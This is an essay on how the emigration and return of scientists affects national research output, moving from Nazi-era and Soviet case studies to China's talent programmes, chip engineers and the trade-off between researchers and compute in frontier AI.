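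Borjas and Doran studied the 11,173 mathematicians who stayed, looking separately at the loss of people who worked on the same topics, people in the same department, and coauthors. Simple comparisons would mislead, because whatever brought one member of a group a job offer from the West might also have affected the others. Borjas and Doran therefore used surnames to predict who would leave. Of the mathematicians with typically Jewish names, 17.4 percent left, compared with 7.8 percent of the rest, because they had faced discrimination at home and Israel offered them citizenship. Mathematicians choosing a research topic in 1980 could not have foreseen that this would deplete some fields and not others.

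When 10 percent of the mathematicians in a field emigrated, the output of those who stayed rose by about 8 percent. Losing department colleagues had no consistent effect, which agrees with Waldinger's findings, and neither did losing an average coauthor. But the 5 percent of mathematicians who had the best coauthors published about 8 percent less when a tenth of those coauthors emigrated, and the decline extended to papers they wrote without the émigrés.

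Mathematicians whose rivals left published more, which makes sense in a system where people often waited years for someone in a research post to retire. They also published more in the leading international journals, so the gain didn't come only from space freed up in Russian ones.

None of this means that the emigration was good for Soviet mathematics, and Borjas and Doran's model shows why. Let *m* be the percentage change in the number of mathematicians. Let *s* be the share of output that comes from resources such as posts and computers, and let *φ* be the percentage by which everyone's productivity rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. In the simplest version of the model, while resources stay fixed, the productivity of a mathematician who remains changes by

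(*φ* − *s*) × *m*.

Suppose that a tenth of the mathematicians leave (*m* = 0.1), that *φ* is 0.1 and that *s* is 0.3. Each person who remains becomes about 2 percent more productive, because there are more posts and more money per head. But there are 10 percent fewer people, so the country's total output falls by about 8 percent. If the government then cuts posts and money by a tenth as well, each remaining person's output falls by *φ* × *m*, or 1 percent, and total output is down by about 11 percent. Success among those who remain is therefore poor evidence that the country has done well.

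Studies of early deaths among star scientists find a similar split between collaborators and rivals, with the advantage that no government chose which scientists were lost. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined the fields that 452 stars had dominated before they died. Collaborators wrote far less in those fields afterward, while other scientists wrote about 8 percent more. Many of these other scientists were new to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

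A country that loses a leading scientist can't count on benefiting when newcomers renew the field, because they might work anywhere. If a Chinese laboratory lost the leading figure in some approach to AI, the people who overturned that approach could as easily be in London as in Beijing.

All these results depend on counting papers and citations, and Azoulay said in a Q&A with *The Scientist* that scientific productivity is measured "badly."

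### Russia since 2022

The software developers who left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 resemble AI researchers more closely than German physicists do. *Digital traces of brain drain* (Wachs, 2023) tracked developers through GitHub, a code-sharing website where users can list their location. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of the Russian developers in the sample listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of developers in similar countries nearby. Another 13.2 percent had hidden their location, compared with 2.4 percent in the other countries. The war drove out about 8 percent of the sample if none of those who hid their location had moved, and about 19 percent if hidden locations above the other countries' rate were all departures. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed, and more central in the network of collaborators.

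Some IT specialists who emigrate keep working remotely for employers at home, which a German physicist who moved from Göttingen to Princeton in 1933 could not do. In December 2022, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's IT workforce, were abroad and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. He had reason to play down the loss, but remote work is common enough in software to make the claim plausible.

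Good figures for AI researchers alone are hard to find. The best-known departure is part of Yandex, the search company that had one of Russia's strongest AI groups. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept a few ventures abroad. One of these, Nebius, now rents out computing power for AI. Some of Russia's engineers thus left with their collaborators, which should hurt the country more than the same number of people leaving separately.

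Russia is not in contention for the most capable model in 2026. Stanford HAI counts few notable models from any country outside the leading three. But Russia was not close to the front in 2021 either, so the exodus of its scientists took away, at most, its chance to catch up.

Even that is hard to establish, because so much else went wrong for Russian AI in the same months. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia on the day of the invasion, and the large Western chipmakers soon stopped selling there. Russian scientists also lost many of their foreign contacts. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that joint work between Ukrainian and Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 percent. Those ties would be expected to suffer most, but isolation alone can damage research. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and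 Waldinger, 2018) studied the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed. It found that scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals afterwards than those who had relied on research from home.

A Russian laboratory short of chips and cut off from foreign colleagues would have fallen behind even if no researchers had left. To find out how much the departures added to the damage, someone would have to use Waldinger's method and compare Russian teams that lost many people with those that lost few, since the same sanctions applied to both. Until then, the Russian case shows that war and repression can drive out a large part of a technical workforce within a year, but not how that affects a country's AI.

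### From German departments to AI companies

The most obvious problem with applying the German evidence to OpenAI or DeepSeek is the timescale. The damage in Germany came largely through weaker students and weaker appointments and accumulated over 47 years, whereas the American lead in AI is a matter of months. In the first few months, the established scientists who stayed in Germany worked about as well as before, so a department lost mainly the work of those who had left. An AI company that lost a tenth of its researchers might similarly lose their work immediately and discover the harm to its recruitment only later. That harm would probably appear sooner than it did in German universities, because AI companies hire constantly and professors can hold their posts for decades.

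AI research is also more collaborative, since hundreds of people may work on one frontier model, while a German mathematician could write a paper alone. People who train a model together are more like coauthors than colleagues in the same department, so the findings on coauthors are the better guide. Those findings suggest that losing a star would harm an AI team's current work, an effect Waldinger did not see among German professors. But the 8 percent fall that Borjas and Doran measured applies only to mathematicians with exceptional coauthors, and a large team has more people who can take over a task. Most departures from a company of thousands would therefore probably have only a small and temporary effect.

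The effect on younger people seems likely to carry over to AI. Waldinger told Clarivate that a colleague at the London School of Economics had found a similar pattern among inventors who hold patents, with younger inventors harmed more by the loss of a star on their team. A company can at least bid for a replacement within weeks. If the quality of hires in Germany fell because nobody wanted to come, a company might reverse such a decline by offering very high pay, an option a German university did not have in 1935.

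Why scientists leave may matter as much as how many leave. A commenter on the Progress Forum essay asked whether the German effect would have been similar if the scientists had died of disease instead. A purge, unlike a departure for a better salary, shows the country's other scientists what the government might do next and discourages foreigners from coming. The German estimates are therefore a better guide to a state that persecutes its researchers than to one whose researchers get better offers abroad. Most of the Chinese graduates who work in California probably left for study or a better job, so multiplying their number by eight to estimate China's loss would be a serious mistake.

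The studies provide even less evidence about countries' scientific rank. Germany lost its leading position in several sciences, and Becker and colleagues write that the refugees helped to solidify a transfer of scientific leadership to the United States. "Solidify" leaves open the possibility that the transfer had already begun. Waldinger's regression can't settle the question, because it compares Göttingen with other German departments, not with Princeton.

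The comparison between losing people and losing equipment applies least well to frontier AI, because science was cheap in the 1940s. After a raid severely damaged the University of Cologne's Chemical Institute, the whole damage claim came to about $300,000 in 2011 money, and the claim for the university's Institute of Applied Physics was a little over $800,000. A department could replace that equipment after the war.

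Losing equipment does more lasting harm when it is specialised. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of 111 fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output. The computing power AI companies depend on is much more like this equipment than like a university building. Waldinger's fourfold difference also compares losing a tenth of a department's professors with losing a tenth of its buildings, without accounting for what each costs. A government deciding whether to spend money on researchers or chips would need to know those costs and how well one can substitute for the other.

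## What a country gains when scientists arrive or return

The gain to the country that receives a scientist can differ from the loss to the country the scientist left. German universities lost many more papers than the dismissed professors wrote, because later appointments were weaker, and no other country gained those additional papers. An arriving scientist can add more than their own work by opening up a field that hardly existed in the new country, or less by taking a post that a local scientist would have filled. Two studies of scientists who came to the United States, one on German chemists and one on Soviet mathematicians, reached nearly opposite conclusions about the overall gain.

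### German chemists

More than 133,000 German Jewish refugees had reached the United States by 1944, about 2,400 of them academics. Some historians credit the chemists among them with putting America ahead in biochemistry almost at once. Others stress the visa obstacles and anti-Semitism that refugees faced. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, the "father" of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

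Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, used patents to measure émigré chemists' effect on American invention. The Nazis dismissed 93 of the 535 academic chemists at German and Austrian universities, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States. The study compared two groups of classes, the categories the American patent office uses to sort inventions: 60 in which émigrés to the United States held American patents, and 106 in which only others among the 535 did.

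American inventors went from 149 patents per class a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, and from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. The increase was about 108 patents larger in the émigré classes, even though these counts leave out the émigrés' own patents. After allowing for several other causes of the difference, such as the age of a technology, Moser and colleagues found 75 extra patents a year, a rise of 31 percent.

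The émigrés might still have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, a factor that influenced where the émigrés worked but had no other connection with American invention. They used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, since those chemists had chosen their topics in Berlin or Vienna without wondering what would flourish in America. In these fields Americans produced 57.8 more patents a year after 1933 than in the others. But a dismissed chemist's old patent raised the chance that a class became an émigré class by only 34 percentage points. If the émigrés were the only link between the old patents and the American increase, their effect on a class was

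57.8 / 0.339 ≈ 170 patents a year,

a rise of 71 percent. Moser and colleagues think this figure is higher because America got less promising refugees, after British universities had hired many of the most prominent, and took them mainly in fields where it was weak. The calculation is fragile, though. A dismissed chemist who settled in Britain could have influenced Americans from there, and the formula would credit that influence to the émigrés in America.

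Even a 31 percent increase in patenting is a lot to credit to 26 professors. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, although some are counted twice because a patent can belong to several classes. The émigrés themselves obtained about ten a year at their peak. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were a small part of a larger movement that included younger chemists in the same fields. The estimate is better read as the effect of that whole movement, and perhaps of other things that favoured these fields during and after the war.

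The increase came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. About 58 more American inventors a year entered each émigré patent class than would be expected from the comparison classes, and three quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors who were already active in the émigrés' fields became no more productive, and by some estimates slightly less so. The process was slow, with the gap between the two groups of classes widest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

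### Soviet mathematicians

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied the emigration of Soviet mathematicians from the American side, and later studied it from the Soviet side. Of the 1,051 mathematicians who left, 336 went to the United States, which already had about 29,400. Between 1992 and 2008, the émigrés published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans.

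Decades of Soviet isolation made the study possible. Soviet officials opened mathematicians' foreign mail. In 1936 the authorities ran a political campaign against Nikolai Luzin, accusing him of saving his main results for foreign journals, and afterwards Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely at home. Soviet and American mathematicians increasingly specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After 1992, American mathematicians suddenly had many new rivals in integral equations but few in statistics.

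Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of fields, on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Moving from 0 to 1 cut a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over the 17 years to 2008, which is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published in that time. The quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet fields also wrote roughly a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 10 percent. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided a similar decline in top papers, but they didn't produce more of them than before. Young mathematicians were hurt most, and many stopped publishing.

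The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the lost American output, so the total hardly grew. Émigrés averaged 27 papers each and Americans 7, so each émigré in effect replaced the output of about four average Americans.

### Why the results differ, and which case AI resembles

Both studies found that established scientists on average gained nothing from the arrivals. They differ on whether there was room for more people. American universities had a roughly fixed number of mathematics posts, and federal funding for academic mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, but all of them refused. In 1991 the unemployment rate among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent. Space in good journals and leading mathematicians'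 time to read were also limited. Chemical patents had no such limit, because the patent office grants as many as qualify and companies can hire more chemists if inventions are profitable.

How much a country gains from arriving scientists depends partly on whether they displace local ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, and ten people arrive who each write three. If the arrivals displace ten locals, output rises from 100 papers to 120. If employers create ten new posts instead, it rises to 130. If the arrivals then attract twenty newcomers who write one paper each, it reaches 150. But if journals print only 100 papers a year, published output stays at 100 in every case.

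The job market in frontier AI looks more like the one in chemistry. Companies bid against one another for researchers and create posts for the people they want. But researchers also need compute for their experiments, and a company can't add chips as quickly as it can hire. Where chips are scarce, a new researcher's experiments displace a colleague's, much as Soviet papers displaced American ones. American export rules make chips scarcer in China, so a Chinese company may gain less from an extra researcher than an American one would, unless that researcher knows how to get more out of the same chips.

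Crowding out also matters less when countries compete to build the best model than when they are compared by how many papers they publish. If an arrival improves the leading team, the country moves forward even if other teams get fewer chips as a result. American mathematics hardly grew after the Soviet émigrés arrived, but it still gained relative to Soviet mathematics, which had lost them.

The chemists' largest effect took two decades to peak, which is too slow to affect a lead in AI measured in months. Over a year or two, a country gains mainly the arrivals' own work and what they can teach the people around them.

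### What arrivals know

Even published research often needs a person to bring it to scientists in another country. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth, although Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959 and English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961. Borjas and Doran also recount how Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, spent 20 years taking a problem to everyone in America who might be able to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

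Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, tested whether scientists who emigrate generally bring their ideas with them. The study examined papers that Russian scientists published between 1980 and 1990, when few Americans could read them. It compared papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who did not. Because the papers did not change, a rise in American citations after the move would suggest that the scientist had brought the ideas along. Ganguli excluded citations by the migrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian coauthor. Citations rose only slightly and for a few years, and more in the life sciences and chemistry than in physics and mathematics.

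This is a careful test of a narrow effect. By the mid-1990s the papers were old, which would lower the citation counts. More importantly, citations can't measure tacit knowledge, because an American who learned a laboratory technique by watching a Russian colleague had nothing to cite. The narrow effect is probably even weaker in AI, since researchers everywhere can read a new paper the day it appears online. A researcher who changes companies is more useful for unpublished knowledge, such as which training runs failed and why.

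Knowledge can also flow back to the country that people leave. Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, used European patent records to follow inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. After moving, they filed 33 percent more patents a year than similar inventors who stayed. Some of that reflects timing, since people tend to move when a good opportunity comes up. Their former co-inventors at home also filed 16 percent more patents a year than inventors whose collaborators had not left. This gain was largest among those who kept working with the inventor who had moved.

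Soviet mathematicians who lost their best coauthors published less, so a collaborator's departure doesn't always help those who stay. Departures probably help more when the collaborators keep in contact. A European inventor who joins an American branch of the same company can easily keep working with the old team and can introduce them to new colleagues.

Prato built these results into a model of the two economies. If Europeans could not move to the United States, long-run annual growth would fall by about 6 percent, or 0.07 percentage points, in both places. A European tax cut large enough to end the brain drain would raise the EU's productivity growth by 3 percent over the first 25 years but lower it by 3 percent in the long run, because inventors would learn less from one another and fewer new American technologies would reach Europe.

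These gains depend on knowledge crossing borders freely. *What happens when inventors migrate?*, a summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, cautions that knowledge may not do so in industries with security restrictions. Frontier AI is becoming such an industry. A researcher in San Francisco who shared training methods with old classmates in Beijing would break an employment contract and possibly the law. China therefore probably gains much less from its researchers abroad than Europe does from its inventors abroad, unless the researchers return.

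### Paying scientists to return to China

The Chinese government has spent heavily on bringing scientists home. Its Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2010, offered scientists under 40 a generous income subsidy and a grant to start a laboratory in China. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) puts the number of recruits at 3,535.

*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compares recruits with an unusually good comparison group, people who received an offer and turned it down. According to *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), the 399 recruits in the first four cohorts had published 2.39 papers a year before returning, while the 73 who declined had published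 2.93. Of those who declined, 89 percent already had faculty posts abroad, compared with 14 percent of the recruits, and their research grants were about seven times as large. The program recruited very good young scientists, but the best had more to give up and tended to stay abroad.

After returning home, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than similar scientists who had stayed abroad. They were last author, the position that usually marks the head of a laboratory in these fields, on 2.4 times as many papers. When the study controlled for funding and team size, that ratio fell to 1.4. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving people in their thirties their own funding and students, which many young scientists in America wait years for.

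*Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares scientists recruited to China with a talent award to others in the same discipline who had started their careers at about the same time and had similar publication records. The recruits went on to publish about 0.9 more papers a year than people who moved to China without the award, and 2.1 more than people who had not changed country. The advantage was larger in expensive fields, including computer science, than in mathematics. Since both groups in the first comparison had moved to China, the award itself seems to have mattered, though the selectors may also have spotted promise that publication counts miss. The study did not compare the recruits with equally well-funded scientists who had spent their whole careers in China, which leaves open whether China would have gained as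 much by giving the same money to scientists who had never left.

China's Young Thousand Talents programme used less than 0.5 percent of the country's academic research budget, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. It was open to all nationalities but attracted very few people who were not Chinese.

Returnees may also improve the work of people around them. Shihang Ru and colleagues examined this in a 2026 working paper, which SCCEI summarises in *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Using a set of elite science journals, they counted 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. When local scientists wrote their first paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of their quality rose by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent three years later. The comparison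 included only locals who already had coauthors abroad, so the gain isn't just the benefit of having an international partner.

Ru and colleagues also found that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17 percent gain among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. That is suspiciously large for one person, especially as Waldinger found no harm to the established scientists in German departments that lost outstanding colleagues. A university improving for other reasons, such as new funding, will attract both returnees and better local scientists. Ru and colleagues found weak or no effects in the life sciences, and their study didn't cover AI.

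### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot

The best-known returnee in AI is Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026) describes his career. Yang studied at Tsinghua University under Tang Jie, who later founded Zhipu, another leading Chinese AI company. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and interned at Google's and Facebook's AI laboratories. During his doctorate he co-wrote well-known papers on Transformer-XL, a design that helped language models handle longer texts, and XLNet, a training method that beat Google's BERT model on 20 language tasks.

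When Yang finished his doctorate in 2019, Apple offered him a senior post and was willing to let him work from Beijing. He turned it down, went home and founded Moonshot in 2023. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy for his departure. Yang's doctoral supervisor, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, agreed that the immigration process can be frightening even for star graduates, but said that most of his foreign students stay and that Yang could have stayed.

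Moonshot, founded by the returnee Yang Zhilin, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American shares fell, as Combs (2026) reported in *Who is Zhilin Yang?*. The profile *Yang Zhilin* (2026) called K3 the most advanced Chinese model yet that anyone can download. So a single returnee can found a company that becomes one of China's leading AI developers within about three years.

It is much harder to say how much of Kimi K3 China owes to Yang's years in Pittsburgh, because anyone could read the two papers, Tsinghua had trained him before Carnegie Mellon did, and DeepSeek built its models with a largely home-trained staff. If Yang had gone to Apple, another company would have had China's best downloadable model that July, and his contribution to China's position is the gap between that model and K3. A researcher's location can also reveal little. If Yang had accepted Apple's offer and worked from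 Beijing, every head count would have listed him as a gain for China while he worked for an American company.

### Chip engineers

Chipmaking provides the clearest cases of know-how crossing borders, because governments have blocked exports of key machines but have not always stopped skilled people from moving. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China.

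Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, moved to Samsung, and in 2017 became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC's best process at the time was 28 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). In a resignation letter in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, and that this would normally take a decade. He stayed, and in 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a phone. SMIC had made the chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, by using an older type in more steps. Liang's letter is not a neutral source on his importance, and SMIC had imported the older machines too. But American officials had expected the ban on EUV machines to hold SMIC back more than it did.

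China has also tried to build its own EUV lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen, and that some of the recruits worked under false names. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Any time China saves would not be due entirely to the engineers, because the team is also copying a design known to work and using parts from older ASML machines.

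These moves could matter for AI in a way that hiring another AI researcher does not. If a chip shortage limits what China's researchers can do, an engineer who helps make more chips lets all of those researchers do more.

### The returnees nobody hears about

Liang is famous because SMIC succeeded. Chiang Shang-yi, who was at least as distinguished and had run research at TSMC while Liang worked there, joined a new Wuhan company called HSMC in 2019. HSMC promised 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips, but it ran out of money and never produced a commercial chip. The two cases together suggest that a star hired from TSMC also needs a working factory and a solvent employer to succeed.

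News coverage has the same bias. Reporters write about Yang because of Kimi K3, but seldom about returnees whose start-ups closed after a year. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) write that coverage of prominent returnees concentrates on why they left and rarely on how serious the loss was. They argue that the loss may be smaller than many people in the United States imagine.

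A fair test has to start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew who would succeed. Sheehan and Zhuang's list of 100 researchers from 2019 meets that condition, but it is short. Two of the ten who went to China founded companies, compared with three of the 87 who stayed in the United States. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Even if the gap is real, researchers who already wanted to start a company may simply have gone where they could most easily raise money and hire a team.

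## How much researchers matter beside computing power and automated research

AI researchers can do little without chips, just as Chiang Shang-yi could do little in Wuhan without a working factory. Many of their ideas for training better models fail, and finding out which ones work takes experiments on expensive hardware. The value of one more researcher therefore depends on how many chips a country has, though Waldinger's comparison of lost staff with lost buildings is little help in estimating how strongly.

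### Researchers and chips in one equation

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, an equation that gives the output for any mix of inputs. A common one is

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r).

*Y* is research output, such as the rate at which a country's laboratories find better training methods. *L* is the number of researchers, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of researchers relative to compute. The exponent *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). If the elasticity is above 1, a country can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. If it is exactly 1, *r* is 0 and the formula is undefined, but as *r* approaches 0 the formula approaches L^a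 × K^(1 − a).

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *K* is 1. Raising *L* from 1 to 10 multiplies output by about 1.8 if the elasticity is 0.5, by 3.2 if it is 1 and by 4.3 if it is 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers could not quite double output, because the supply of chips would be fixed.

One hypothetical country has 1 unit of researchers and 1 unit of chips, so its output is 1. Another has twice as many researchers but a tenth of the chips. The table shows the second country's output.

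| Elasticity | Its output | If it doubles its researchers | If it doubles its chips | If a tenth of its researchers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | +2% | +91% | −0.5% |
| 1 | 0.45 | +41% | +41% | −5% |
| 2 | 0.75 | +79% | +16% | −8% |

If a tenth of its researchers left, the country with plenty of chips would lose about 5 percent of its output, whichever elasticity is right. The country short of chips might lose far more than that or almost nothing, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers who moved from the country short of chips to the one with plenty would add 0.09 to output there and subtract only 0.001 at home. A country can therefore lose little output through emigration and still have reason to worry about what its rival gains.

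### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that can't will keep the ratio nearly fixed. If *w* is the wage and *p* the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will choose

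ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant,

where σ is the elasticity. The slope of a line through the data is then the estimate.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would favor a country with many researchers and few chips. With *a* at 0.5, two and a half times as many researchers would make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. But a second version of the model gave an estimate of −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so no number of extra researchers would make up for the shortage.

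The two versions differ in the input they pair with researchers. The first uses raw compute, which has become far cheaper relative to wages even as companies have spent a growing share of their money on it. This suggests that compute is replacing some other input. The second uses experiments at close to the scale of the best current models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages. If companies still spend a growing share of their money on these experiments as the price rises, they presumably can't do without them.

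The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on that ratio, so the second version assumes the number never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make its estimate badly wrong. Both versions treat all employees as equally good, so neither can show how much a star scientist is worth.

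More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

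Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a test of the elasticity, because AI help amounts to extra research labour. If compute were a strict bottleneck, more labour without faster compute growth should have changed little. He concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but that a bottleneck could still appear later.

The argument is good, but it relies on an imprecise measurement. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, a speed-up of 1.8 takes nine times as much labour, which seems a lot, but a speed-up of 1.4 takes only 2.3 times as much. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the doubling but notes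 that results from public models alone could also fit a single jump in ability, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The evidence against a single jump comes from models Anthropic has not released.

A single elasticity may also be too simple. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute used for experiments, for running AI systems and for training the final model, and any of the three could be the bottleneck. A country might have enough chips to discover a better training method but too few to train the largest model with it.

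### How far China is behind in chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that it has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) and its cost at $6.4 billion. Together, these figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Horinger should grow to 141,000 by early 2028.

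Two sites may not represent their countries, but chip production shows a similar pattern. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up.

Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which American rules long left them fairly free to do. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about 12 times what Horinger has. Comparisons of domestic chips therefore overstate how short of compute Chinese researchers have been, though a foreign government can cut off chips rented abroad much more easily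 than chips in Inner Mongolia.

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grew four to five times a year in the early 2020s. At that rate, a country with a fourteenth of the leader's compute would be about 21 months behind, and one with a twenty-fifth about 26 months. The American agency that tested DeepSeek's model put the lag at eight months. This calculation is rough because a country need not use all its chips on one model, but something has evidently helped Chinese laboratories keep up. Rented chips have helped, and good researchers may have too, as may knowledge that reaches China from America without anyone moving.

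### Following without hiring the inventors

Published papers are the oldest way for ideas to spread between labs. In 2017 a group at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and researchers everywhere could build one without hiring any of its inventors. Papers from the leading American companies now reveal less, but a follower that learns a rival has made an approach work still no longer has to use computing power to find out whether it is possible.

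The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, adapt it or use it as the starting point for another. Developers who build on it avoid most of the original training cost but don't learn how the first developer chose the data or what went wrong during development.

A follower can also train its model on a rival model's outputs, which is known as distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In an experiment reported in its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained one copy of a mid-sized open Alibaba model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and another copy on solutions written by the much larger R1. On a well-known American mathematics competition, the first copy solved 47 percent of the problems and the second 72.6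 percent. Distilling another company's model is harder, because American developers mostly hide their models' full reasoning and a rival sees only the final answers.

Distillation and open weights can help a follower get close to the leader, but they don't by themselves put it ahead, because they require a better model to copy. They also help least with tacit knowledge.

These routes are now narrowing. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented outside China and distillation. If they succeed, Chinese companies will have fewer ways to learn how American ones train their models, other than hiring people who have done it. Restrictions on chips and model outputs could therefore make individual researchers more valuable to China.

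### Talent, chips or engineers

Amy Zegart, co-author of the Hoover study of DeepSeek's staff, comes closest to arguing that talent decides which states lead in AI. She argues that national power rests increasingly on what a country's people know, and that the United States is neglecting both its schools and its ability to attract foreigners. Her best example is DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with fewer chips than its American rivals and a team trained largely in China. But China already employs more of the researchers who publish at the leading AI conference than the United States does, and it is still behind.

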